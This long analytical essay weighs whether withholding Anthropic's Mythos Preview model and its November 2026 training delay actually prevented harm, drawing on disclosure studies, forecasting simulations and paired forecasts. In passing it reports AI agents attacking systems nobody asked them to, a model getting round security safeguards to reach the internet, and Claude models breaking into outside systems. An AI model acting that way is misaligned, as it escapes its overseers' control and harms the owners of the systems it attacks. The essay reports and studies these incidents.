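OpenAI's safeguards may explain the calm. The company restricts risky hacking requests on the public version of GPT-5.5 and offers a looser version only to vetted professionals. If these limits are the reason, the calm doesn't show that the underlying model is harmless, but it does suggest that Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview with strict safeguards instead of withholding it. Wiblin thought this would probably have been fine. The Fable 5 episode gives some reason to doubt that, because the government acted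 over a claimed flaw in safeguards of this kind.

Breaches may also have gone unnoticed, or attackers may have been slow to change their methods. In Mosk's data on flaws in Chinese products that attackers did exploit, the first public sign of exploitation came a median of 175 days after publication, much longer than the seven weeks of evidence available to the sceptics.

Finally, Mythos Preview may have been more capable than GPT-5.5, in which case GPT-5.5's release shows little about what releasing the stronger model would have done. Epoch AI's measurements support this explanation for exploits and suggest that the sceptics were wrong to assume the two models were about equal.

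The public evidence isn't enough to tell how much each of these four explanations contributed. Together they make the sceptics' argument weak, but they don't show that withholding the model prevented any harm.

### Open models and the rise in exploited flaws

Attackers did not have to wait for Anthropic or OpenAI, because other developers publish open models that anyone can download and run. OpenAI faced the same problem, substitution, when two students copied GPT-2. On 16 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model that scores 21.4 on ExploitBench, less than half of Mythos Preview's score. Mosk cites an AISI estimate that the best Chinese models are four to seven months behind American models on hacking tasks.

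By that estimate, an open model as good as Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November 2026, but Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead, so it might take longer. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written in April, put the usual lag at 6 to 18 months. Its guess was that running a model of this size would take about a hundred specialised chips at roughly $10,000 a day, which few criminals could afford. In Mosk's study, which runs to September, the Chinese models were still well behind.

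A weaker open model can be more useful to an attacker than a stronger hosted one. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, notes that companies log how people use hosted models, so an attacker who uses one risks exposing targets and methods. Nobody keeps such logs for a downloaded model. Attackers who worry about this might have avoided a public version of Mythos Preview too, in which case withholding it made no difference to them.

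From January to August 2026, attackers exploited 141 of that year's new flaws, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a monthly rate about two thirds higher. These figures come from Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), as reported in Greig's news article *Google* (2026). Google's researchers attribute the increase mainly to attackers turning recently published flaws into attacks more quickly, possibly by using AI to compare a program before and after a repair. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) also describes attackers moving to autonomous attacks, but that post promotes Google's own defensive products.

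Google was still describing this shift in mid-November, which suggests that attackers needed time to adapt and makes the quiet spring even less informative. The figures also show that attackers had plenty to work with without Mythos Preview. If they mostly used flaws that vendors had already published, they had little need for a model that excels at finding unknown ones. But Mythos Preview's clearest lead was in writing exploits, the skill needed to turn a published flaw into an attack.

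Another reason to think the restriction did some good is that criminals were already using AI for this work. In May, according to HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors*, Google caught a criminal group with an exploit that AI had helped it build for a flaw not yet publicly known. Google said its discovery may have prevented mass use of the exploit. A group like that would very likely have tried a public Mythos Preview too. Withholding the model probably prevented some attacks compared with releasing it without safeguards. A release on GPT-5.5's terms is the more realistic alternative, but the evidence that withholding the model prevented attacks compared with that is much thinner, and nobody has a good estimate of how many it prevented or how serious they would have been.

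### Substitution as company policy

Several AI companies had already included the substitution argument in their safety frameworks, which set out the precautions a dangerous model requires. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that by October 2025 at least six of the thirteen organisations with such a framework referred to risk relative to competitors' models.

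OpenAI's version let the company adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones, as long as this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's version allowed weaker safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate. Meta treated a model as critical only if a threat would not occur without "this particular model". This is the but-for test from negligence law, with every rival's model counted as another possible source of the threat.

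These clauses are counterfactual claims made in advance. They assume that people blocked by one company will use another's model instead. Whether this is true matters a great deal. In an invented example, 100 people a year try to use AI for an attack. Ten use a rival's unguarded model and succeed. The other 90 use a well-guarded model, which stops 81. If its developer drops the safeguards, all 100 succeed instead of 19.

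| Share of blocked attackers who switch to the rival's model | Successful attacks with safeguards | Successful attacks without safeguards | Attacks the safeguards prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 100 | 81 |
| One third | 46 | 100 | 54 |
| Two thirds | 73 | 100 | 27 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The argument for dropping the safeguards holds only in the last row. Some attackers will be too lazy, too unskilled or too attached to one product to switch. The argument also doesn't apply to accidents. Williams and colleagues point out that harms such as bad medical advice grow with the number of users, whatever other companies do.

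Before a company can use such a clause, it also has to judge a rival's model correctly, which the confusion over the two versions of Mythos Preview shows is hard. Anyone comparing GPT-5.5 with the early version would have concluded that the two models were equal. If OpenAI had been looking for permission to loosen its own safeguards in April, it could have made that mistake in good faith. Judging a rival's safeguards is even harder, because companies keep many of them confidential.

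Williams and colleagues also worry that standards could erode gradually. If each company accepts a little more risk than the last released model posed, the total increase can become large without anyone making a big decision, just as each new version of GPT-2 looked harmless compared with the one before. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. It seems reasonable for a company to ask whether its safeguards still achieve anything, but a company that would save money by dropping them is a poor judge, and it should at least have to publish its estimate of how many people would switch to another model.

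### What defenders did with early access

The best evidence that early access helped defenders is a November 2026 study by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London. It uses difference-in-differences, the method economists applied to Italy's block on ChatGPT. The treated group is the twelve launch partners plus IBM, which joined on 19 May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. None of them could join, because Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025.

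Mosk counted the flaws in each firm's products that became public each month from October 2025 to September 2026. Before the launch, a Glasswing firm averaged 29 a month and a Chinese firm 0.6, so comparing raw counts would be misleading. Mosk instead used logarithms to compare percentage growth. The method assumes that both groups' disclosures would have grown by the same percentage without Glasswing.

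Disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 extra flaws per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which allow the most damage, rose about two and a half times. The increase included both flaws that a crash can confirm, which AI finds easily, and flaws that require an understanding of what a program is supposed to do.

Most of these flaws seem to be new discoveries. The median time between a firm reserving an identifying number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. It would have grown if the firms had been clearing out old reports. Flaws found by the firms' own security teams, who had the model, rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32, while reports from outside researchers roughly tripled. The firms fixed reported flaws about as fast as before.

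### Is the comparison fair?

Mosk reran the analysis in several ways. The percentages below are converted from the paper's logarithms.

| Comparison | Estimated rise in Glasswing firms' disclosures |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | 119% |
| The 27 best-known Chinese firms only | about 90% |
| Chinese firms, allowing the Glasswing firms their own long-run trend | 99% |
| Chinese firms, separating out any change from February 2026 | 63% |
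| 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 only | 40% |
| Pretend launch in April 2025 | −3% |

The pretend launch is a placebo test, and it showed almost no effect, which is reassuring. In the months just before the real launch, however, the gap between the two groups ranged from 3% above to 38% below its February 2026 level. These differences are consistent with chance under Mosk's test, but they are large enough that a modest trend could go undetected.

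Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison group in other ways too. A 2021 law requires them to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they share abroad, and five firms account for about two thirds of their disclosures. If Beijing had told firms to publish less after the launch, the comparison would have made the Glasswing firms look better than they were. Mosk checked for this and found that Chinese disclosures rose from 157 to 193 a month, and that independent researchers, who can publish without a vendor's permission, were also finding more flaws in Chinese products. Russian firms were also barred, but nine of them had only ten flaws between them in the period, too few to affect the result or test it.

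The comparison with large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Intel and Fortinet, is more natural, but it gives a much smaller effect, partly because it covers a shorter period. Mosk had to end it in May because some of those firms may have gained access in June, and the effect measured against Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months than later. Even so, a reader who distrusts the Chinese comparison is left with only the 40% estimate, whose margin of error just reaches zero.

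Some of the gap with Chinese firms may also come from ordinary American AI tools. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February to anyone outside the barred countries. When Mosk allowed for a separate change starting that month, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by 57% then and by a further 63% after the launch. But Glasswing partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, so it may have caused part of the 57% rise.

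The effect of spending is harder to separate from the effect of access to the model. Epoch AI suggested that a surge in spending might explain the jump in disclosures, since older models might have found the same flaws if anyone had paid for a long enough search. The partners got $100 million in credits along with the model, and CyberScoop reports that the strongest models can cost far more per task. Mozilla also used the model, and its fixes to Firefox give a rough idea of how much new search tools and the model each contributed. According to Wiblin, Mozilla fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025, about 65 a month in February and March with Opus 4.6 and those tools, and 423 in April, when Mythos Preview arrived. Both the tools and the model seem to have mattered, although more searching probably explains some of the April figure as well.

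Spillover probably made Mosk's estimate of the benefit to Glasswing firms too low. Many outside researchers earn bounties by reporting flaws to vendors. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code, which raised disclosures in the comparison group.

The result that Glasswing firms found many more flaws still stands. But Mosk compares firms that had the model with firms that did not, so the study measures how much the model helped defenders, not what withholding it from everyone else achieved. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, Microsoft and Google would have had it too. The value of withholding it depends on how long defenders had it while attackers had nothing similar.

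### Fewer exploited flaws, or more unexploited ones?

Finding flaws first is useful only if attackers would otherwise have found them. Mosk reports that attackers initially exploited 1.4% of Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure, and that this share then fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. Quoted alone, this result may make the evidence that Glasswing prevented attacks seem stronger than it is.

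Attackers exploited about 6.5 of the flaws that the Glasswing firms disclosed each month, counting exploits within three months of disclosure, both before and after the launch. That is 1.7% of the flaws if the firms disclose 380 in a month, but 0.8% if they disclose 800. Mosk uses the term "dilution" for this drop in the share exploited when the number exploited stays the same.

Dilution is still some good news, because publishing a flaw tells attackers where to look, and more than doubling the number published did not visibly increase the number exploited. Mosk's margin of error for the change in the number exploited runs from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of about 40%, so it rules out a doubling but little else.

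If defenders had beaten attackers to dangerous flaws, the number of zero-days (flaws that attackers are already using when the vendor learns of them) should have dropped. It did not, but the Glasswing firms had only about four a month. At that rate we would expect about 24 in six months, or 18 if the true rate had fallen by a quarter, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Attackers had also probably prepared most of the zero-days they used in 2026 before April, so a drop might still appear in 2027.

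The data on shares are also limited. Only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws were exploited within three months, compared with 59 of the Glasswing firms'. Mosk considers the falling share suggestive but not established, which seems right.

### Thousands of findings and 217 fixes

A much less flattering count appeared the same month. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines the ledger in which Anthropic records flaws it has found. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and exploits, so it gains from attention to this subject, but anyone can check its figures against the ledger. (Mosk used VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws as well.)

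On 2 November the ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked 217 (about 0.6%) as fixed, but most of the findings had never reached anyone who could fix them. The breakdown below combines figures from VulnCheck and Poireault (2026), *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 |
| Listed individually in the public ledger | 7,349 |
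| Of those, duplicates | 1,654 |
| Of those, withdrawn | 419 |
| Of those, not yet reported to the software's maintainers | 193 |
| Of those, reported but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Of those, marked as fixed | 217 |

Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the roughly 5,100 flaws they knew about. That figure is probably too low, since VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, twice the ledger's count of fixes. Attackers had exploited two of the 442.

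VulnCheck and Mosk can both be right because they count different things. Anthropic's ledger covers flaws that the company found and reported, largely in open-source software, while Mosk counts flaws in the Glasswing firms' own products. If Microsoft uses Mythos Preview to find and fix a flaw in Windows, that flaw counts in Mosk's data but needn't appear in Anthropic's ledger. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the Glasswing firms, while VulnCheck's count averages 63 a month.

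Mosk's finding that fixing did not slow down also covers only flaws that somebody fixed and disclosed. Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month of the launch, and most were still undisclosed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. In October the company said it had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidate flaws by hand. Finding a flaw protects no one until somebody fixes it, and the head start runs out in the meantime.

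The number of duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November, though some of the increase may reflect a change in bookkeeping. VulnCheck attributes the rise to other people finding the flaws first while Anthropic's reports were pending. If so, someone else would have reported more than a fifth of the listed flaws anyway, and an attacker could have found them in that time too.

The curl project shows the burden on maintainers. Huge numbers of programs use curl to transfer data, and its code is among the most heavily checked anywhere. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview initially found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. In November, Stenberg was working through 45 more reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34, he had rejected 19 and confirmed six as minor,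 with nine left to judge.

So he rejected about three quarters of those he had judged, while Anthropic claimed that 94.2% of its findings were real. The two figures may not conflict, because some maintainers now get reports that no person at Anthropic has checked, but his rejections still count against the 94.2% figure. Curl is also an extreme case. Firefox is heavily tested too, but its maintainers fixed hundreds of flaws in a single month.

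Greig reports that monthly disclosures across the industry rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and that attackers also exploited more flaws. Mosk's count for the Glasswing firms stayed flat, which could mean that early access protected them from this rise, but the numbers are too small to tell.

Google's researchers also saw that after one flaw was disclosed in February, a group of attackers was using it within four days, and five more groups within a week.

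When attackers can act within four days, a vendor's fix helps only the customers who install it in time. Mosk has no data on how quickly customers install fixes.

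## Anthropic's training delay of November 2026

Mosk and VulnCheck could study the restricted release of Mythos Preview because months of published flaws and fixes followed it. Nobody can yet study the measures that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 in this way, because most of their effects are still to come. The evidence so far consists of simulations and forecasts. These are uncertain, but hindsight can't have distorted them because they predate the outcomes.

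### What Amodei announced

The announcement covered three separate measures. Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests.

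Amodei said Anthropic delayed training because the next generation of models needed better alignment and security than the company had at the time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key paragraph of his statement. Anthropic wanted time to make the model behave as its developers intend and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he might extend the delay in January if he is not satisfied with progress.

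The 14-day wait is instead meant to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI companies increasingly use their newest models to help build the next ones. Amodei fears that this process could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. He describes the wait as a small first step and wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Amodei (2026) had already raised his worries in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and he feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He also wrote that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment. We can judge the November measures against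 this standard.

### How much time the measures gain

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, estimated the effects a day after the announcement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, puts the median effect of the six-week delay at only 2 to 3 days' postponement of dangerous capabilities. The 14-day wait has a much larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up while AI takes over AI research.

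These figures come from a simulation that the group runs with and without a policy, much as atmospheric scientists simulated the world with and without the Montreal Protocol. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains an earlier version. It starts from measurements by the evaluator METR of how long a task AI can complete, and projects when AI will do all of a company's coding. AI then gets better at "research taste" (choosing which experiments to run and learning from them). Better AI speeds up research, which in turn improves AI. If this loop is strong enough, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. Progress slows if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's research taste improves.

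In most runs of that version, better software contributed more to progress than additional computing power did. This helps explain why postponing one pretraining run has so little effect. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the six weeks, so the run that starts in January can use better methods than one started in November, which makes up most of the lost time.

The 14-day wait slows the loop and applies again to each new model. Each wait sets research back by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose research goes four times as fast with the newest model as with no AI, and three times as fast with the one before it. In 14 days with the older model, researchers do three quarters of the work they would have done with the newer one, so they lose three and a half days. These small losses add up over successive models, so the delay is longer for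 later milestones.

The mathematician Olle Häggström made a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström 2026). He assumed that six more generations of models remain before Anthropic loses control and that no progress happens during the waits, which gives a total delay of 84 days (6 × 14). He considered this far too little. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's simulation in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They attribute the small effect to research continuing with a model that is only slightly worse.

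For comparison, the table also includes a stronger proposal. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) suggests letting companies use at most 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable.

| Measure | What arrives later | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up | AI that can do all AI research | about 2 weeks |
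| 14-day wait, kept up | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept up | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60 to 90-day wait | AI that can do all AI research | about 2 months |
| 60 to 90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% limit on computing power for capabilities | Rapid self-improvement of AI | about a year |

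None of Amodei's own measures comes close to gaining the extra year or two he hoped for in September. Even the law he proposes would gain only about four months by these estimates. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had suggested a much longer wait, letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

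### How far to trust the simulation

Lifland says the estimates for the 60 to 90-day wait are highly uncertain medians of wide distributions. They also rest on the generous assumption that the wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. A company that could call an improvement too minor to count would wait less. For the six-week delay, he thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the effect, so the true figure may be more than 2 to 3 days, though still far less than six weeks.

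In its 2025 description of the simulation, the group acknowledged that only some of the settings come from data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". Rebuilding the simulation that year pushed back its forecast for fully automated coding by roughly three to five years, and the rebuilding influenced the group's views more than new evidence did. One of the group's forecasters trusted the simulation even less on how fast AI would improve after coding was fully automated, which is when a waiting period matters most.

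The difference between two runs can still be more reliable than either run's dates, because many errors affect both runs equally and cancel out. For example, if METR's measurements overstate what AI can do, both runs reach each milestone too early. But an error about how much the newest model speeds up research does not cancel, because that speedup is what a delay takes away. Atmospheric scientists could check their models against decades of ozone measurements, but forecasters have little data for checking this part of theirs, because AI has only recently begun to speed up AI research noticeably.

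The estimates also depend on what Anthropic and its rivals do next. Anthropic calls the 14-day wait an experiment and could drop it. If a rival reaches the same capabilities first, the delay postpones them only for Anthropic. For now, at least one rival has also slowed down. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got round security safeguards to reach the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

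### What Anthropic does with the time

A delay can reduce harm by making dangerous AI arrive later or by making it safer when it arrives. The simulation covers only the later arrival, but for a six-week delay the added safety could easily matter more. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2028 is 10%, spread evenly over two years. Moving everything back by two and a half days would lower that chance by about 0.03 percentage points. If the security and alignment work done in the six weeks cut the risk by a twentieth, the chance would fall by half a percentage point, about fifteen times as much.

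Amodei made a similar argument in September. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He believes researchers can learn more from current models, so extra time is more useful now. That is plausible, but it means the case for the November delay depends on what Anthropic's staff get done by January, and Anthropic could publish good evidence about that.

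An assessment could begin by confirming that there was a delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. If so, the company would have done nothing differently, and the delay could not have prevented any harm. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to an employee's, so they could check planning documents from before the decision and report whether a November start was realistic.

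Staff and computing power are the next things to check. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports Amodei saying that more than 100 technical employees had moved from teams that advance capabilities to alignment and related work. Outsiders can't tell how long they will stay or what they are doing. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish how they divide their computing power, with an independent auditor checking the figures. Their hypothetical company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 4% for other research. Audited figures from Anthropic for October and December would show how much computing power had moved.

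Audits of this kind would help with the 14-day wait too. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland 2026) argues that even a simple delay in using a new model can't be verified without knowing what all the company's computers are doing, because staff could run the model on unmonitored machines. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that the waiting period start when the company files a hash of the model with an auditor. Anthropic used the same technique to commit to its descriptions of undisclosed software flaws. Filing a hash fixes the date and the exact version of the model, but the auditor still needs access to the company's records to see whether anybody used the model early.

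The most useful evidence would be about results. Anthropic says it wants a higher standard, so it could publish that standard, say where it fell short in November, and report in January whether it had met it. It has already published other goals and reported on them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists a goal, set in February, of finding weaknesses in its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The target date was 1 January 2027, and the company says it met the goal on 6 October. Because Anthropic had published the goal and the date beforehand, it could not lower the standard unnoticed.

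In that example, Anthropic finished nearly three months early without delaying any training, so meeting a goal in January would not prove that the November delay was the reason. It would be much stronger evidence if the company reported a specific flaw that its staff found during the six weeks and that would otherwise have affected the new model, such as a way to steal the weights that the November plan left open. An extension beyond January would also be informative, because a company that had only wanted good publicity would have little reason to delay further.

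Anthropic had joined the stock market only eleven days before the announcement, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that its shares rose on the news. Investors may have thought the delay would cost the company little, or they may have liked what it implied about the company's caution, so the rise is weak evidence of whether the delay was genuine.

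### Forecasts in pairs

None of the simulated figures is an estimate of harm. One way to get such an estimate is to ask forecasters, before anyone knows the outcome, how likely the harm is with the policy (p1) and without it (p0). The probability of prevented harm depends on p1 and p0.

Forecasters can estimate the risk of harm with and without a delay, but only one of the two forecasts can ever be scored. Suppose Ann and Ben forecast whether a Claude model will break into an outside computer system by mid-2027. This had already happened three times by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Ann and Ben both say 20% if Anthropic delays training. Without the delay, Ann says 50% and Ben says 22%. The delay goes ahead and no break-in happens, so only their 20% forecasts can be scored.

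Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Ann and Ben both score 0.2², or 0.04, even though Ann thought the delay would lower the risk by 30 points and Ben thought it would lower it by 2. They disagreed only about the risk without the delay, and the score doesn't include those forecasts, so Ann would have scored the same if she had put that risk at 90%.

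Paired forecasts can also mislead before anyone scores them. If people forecast the risk with and without a delay before Anthropic decides, they may assume it would delay only after alarming test results, and so give a higher risk for the case with the delay. The delay then looks dangerous because the forecasts reflect the assumed test results as well as the effect of delaying. To avoid this, whoever asks the questions has to tell forecasters to assume the same test results in both cases.

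Randomising the decision would solve both problems. If a company drew lots to decide whether each new model waited 14 days or 60, the choice would carry no information about the model's test results, and both kinds of forecast would eventually be scored. Anthropic would learn more from its "experiment" this way than by giving every model the same wait. But a company trains only a few frontier models a year, so it could learn about frequent outcomes, such as the speed of research or minor incidents, and almost nothing about catastrophes. It also would not be sensible for a company to draw lots over a danger it took seriously.

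IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, used simulated worlds instead in a programme called FOCUS (Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings). Forecasters studied a record of events in a simulated world, such as a run of the strategy game Civilization V, and then estimated what would have happened if something had been different. The organisers could score these estimates by rerunning the simulation with that change. This is a good way to find out which methods and people do well at such questions. The skill may not carry over to real events, though, because a game has fixed rules that a forecaster can learn, while governments and AI companies change theirs.

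Another approach doesn't require knowing the true answer. In 2021, Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues described "reciprocal scoring", in which each forecaster tries to predict what a separate group of skilled forecasters will say. In a test on questions that did resolve, people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored against the actual outcomes. The researchers then used the method to estimate how many deaths different Covid policies would prevent. Ann would have a reason not to say 90%, since she would expect the other group to give a lower figure. But both groups can share a mistake, and their agreement would then look like accuracy. This is a serious worry for AI, where forecasters read much of the same material.

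Forecasters' records on related questions are also useful. If Ann's other forecasts about AI incidents have been far better than Ben's, her unscored figure deserves more weight, though someone can predict how often incidents happen without knowing how well a safeguard works.

### A survey about epidemics and safeguards

A 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, shows how paired forecasts can be useful. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with excellent records to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. Participants estimated the current risk, then the risk under various conditions, including new AI abilities and new safeguards.

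| Situation | Median expert's estimate of the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No new AI abilities | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| The same AI ability, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and restrictions on AI models to prevent misuse. The median estimates were that the AI ability would multiply the risk by five and that the safeguards would remove almost all of the increase. The experts gave both figures at the same time and before any outcome, so they could not adjust the baseline afterwards to make a policy look good.

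The safeguards would lower the yearly risk of an epidemic from 1.5% to 0.4%, a reduction of 1.1 percentage points. After a year with the safeguards and no epidemic, the probability that they had prevented one would be 1.1 out of 99.6, or about 1.1%. Even so, because an epidemic would cause more than 100,000 deaths, the safeguards would save at least 1,100 lives a year on average.

Scoring these forecasts would take lifetimes. An annual risk of 1.5% implies one such epidemic about every 67 years, and a risk of 0.4% implies one every 250. The chance of a decade without one is 86% at the higher risk and 96% at the lower, so someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would be only 53% confident in the lower risk after such a decade.

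The median expert in the survey expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but tests in 2025 showed that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so. This suggests treating the experts' other answers on AI with caution, though predicting how fast a technology improves is a different skill from judging how laboratory work goes wrong. It also meant that, by the experts' own estimates, the higher risk was already present.

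A similar survey could ask forecasters about Anthropic's measures, using outcomes they would see within a year or two, such as thefts of model weights or unauthorised break-ins by AI agents. January would be a good deadline, because Anthropic will either start training or extend the delay then.

### Does Anthropic's existence lower the total risk?

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes a much larger claim. Amodei founded Anthropic believing that a company that built AI carefully could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist, and he thinks its record "validates the overall strategy".

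He calls the mechanism the "Race to the Top". Other companies copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and match its practices to compete for staff and customers. For example, when somebody accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

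Amodei also concedes the main objection, which is that being ahead does more to improve other companies' practices but "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic therefore induces its rivals both to race towards superintelligence and to copy its safety practices. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers those practices woefully inadequate. He also notes that Amodei accepts in a footnote that a company can encourage good practices without being the leader, only less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could have had some of the benefit while adding less to the race.

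A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave rough numbers for the case in favour. Suppose AI goes well with 80% probability if Anthropic develops it first and with 60% if somebody else does. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of winning, the overall chance of a good outcome is about 67% with Anthropic in the race and 60% without it. Anthropic would give up that 7-point advantage by stopping alone, but the advantage disappears if its presence speeds everyone up enough to lower both probabilities by 7 points. So the argument depends on how much Anthropic accelerates the others, which the commenter's numbers leave out.

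Amodei opposes a halt partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which train on the output of American models and could steal American methods. If that is right, a company that advances the American frontier also helps its Chinese competitors, which adds to the harm of racing. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power, and that slowing down would not reduce it.

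It is also unclear what would have happened without Anthropic. Its founders came from OpenAI, and if they had stayed, OpenAI might have become more cautious, or it might have had the same leaders and an even larger lead. They might also have founded a research institute that trained no frontier models. Anthropic could look good compared with one of these outcomes and bad compared with another. Häggström thinks the important alternative is for Amodei to stop unilaterally, which he can still do. He believes anyone on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever their rivals do. His argument concerns what Anthropic should do now, and the company could have lowered the risk so far and still be wrong to continue.

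Several parts of the claim can be checked, beginning with whether rivals copied Anthropic. Anthropic published its safety framework, which ties stricter precautions to more dangerous abilities, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, which fits Amodei's account. But the British government had asked AI companies to publish their safety policies before a summit in November 2023, so some might have written similar documents anyway. The frameworks, including Anthropic's, also came to include clauses that let a company weaken its safeguards when a rival does, which suggests that competition can spread exceptions as well as good practices.

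A researcher could easily test the recruitment story by asking people who turned down other companies for Anthropic what reasons they gave, and comparing the dates of their refusals with those companies' later changes in policy. At present the only public evidence is Amodei's recollection, and a founder remembers cases that support the founding idea more easily than cases that don't, as Tetlock's experts did with their theories.

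Acceleration is harder to measure, but internal documents could help. If rivals moved training runs or releases forward in the weeks after Anthropic launched a strong model, the change would appear in their planning records. Courts sometimes obtain such records, and embedded evaluators could summarise them without revealing trade secrets. This evidence also matters to anyone who credits Anthropic with its rivals' safety practices, because the same influence could have sped up their development.

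Forecasters could use the November measures to test the Race to the Top in advance. They could estimate now how likely OpenAI or Google is to adopt a waiting period of at least 14 days by the end of 2027, and how likely that would have been if Anthropic had not adopted one. Only the first forecast could be scored, but if many labs adopted waiting periods and cited Anthropic's example, that would be good evidence of its influence, as Connor Leahy's explanation was for GPT-2. Training delays are a poorer test, because OpenAI's came two months before Anthropic's.
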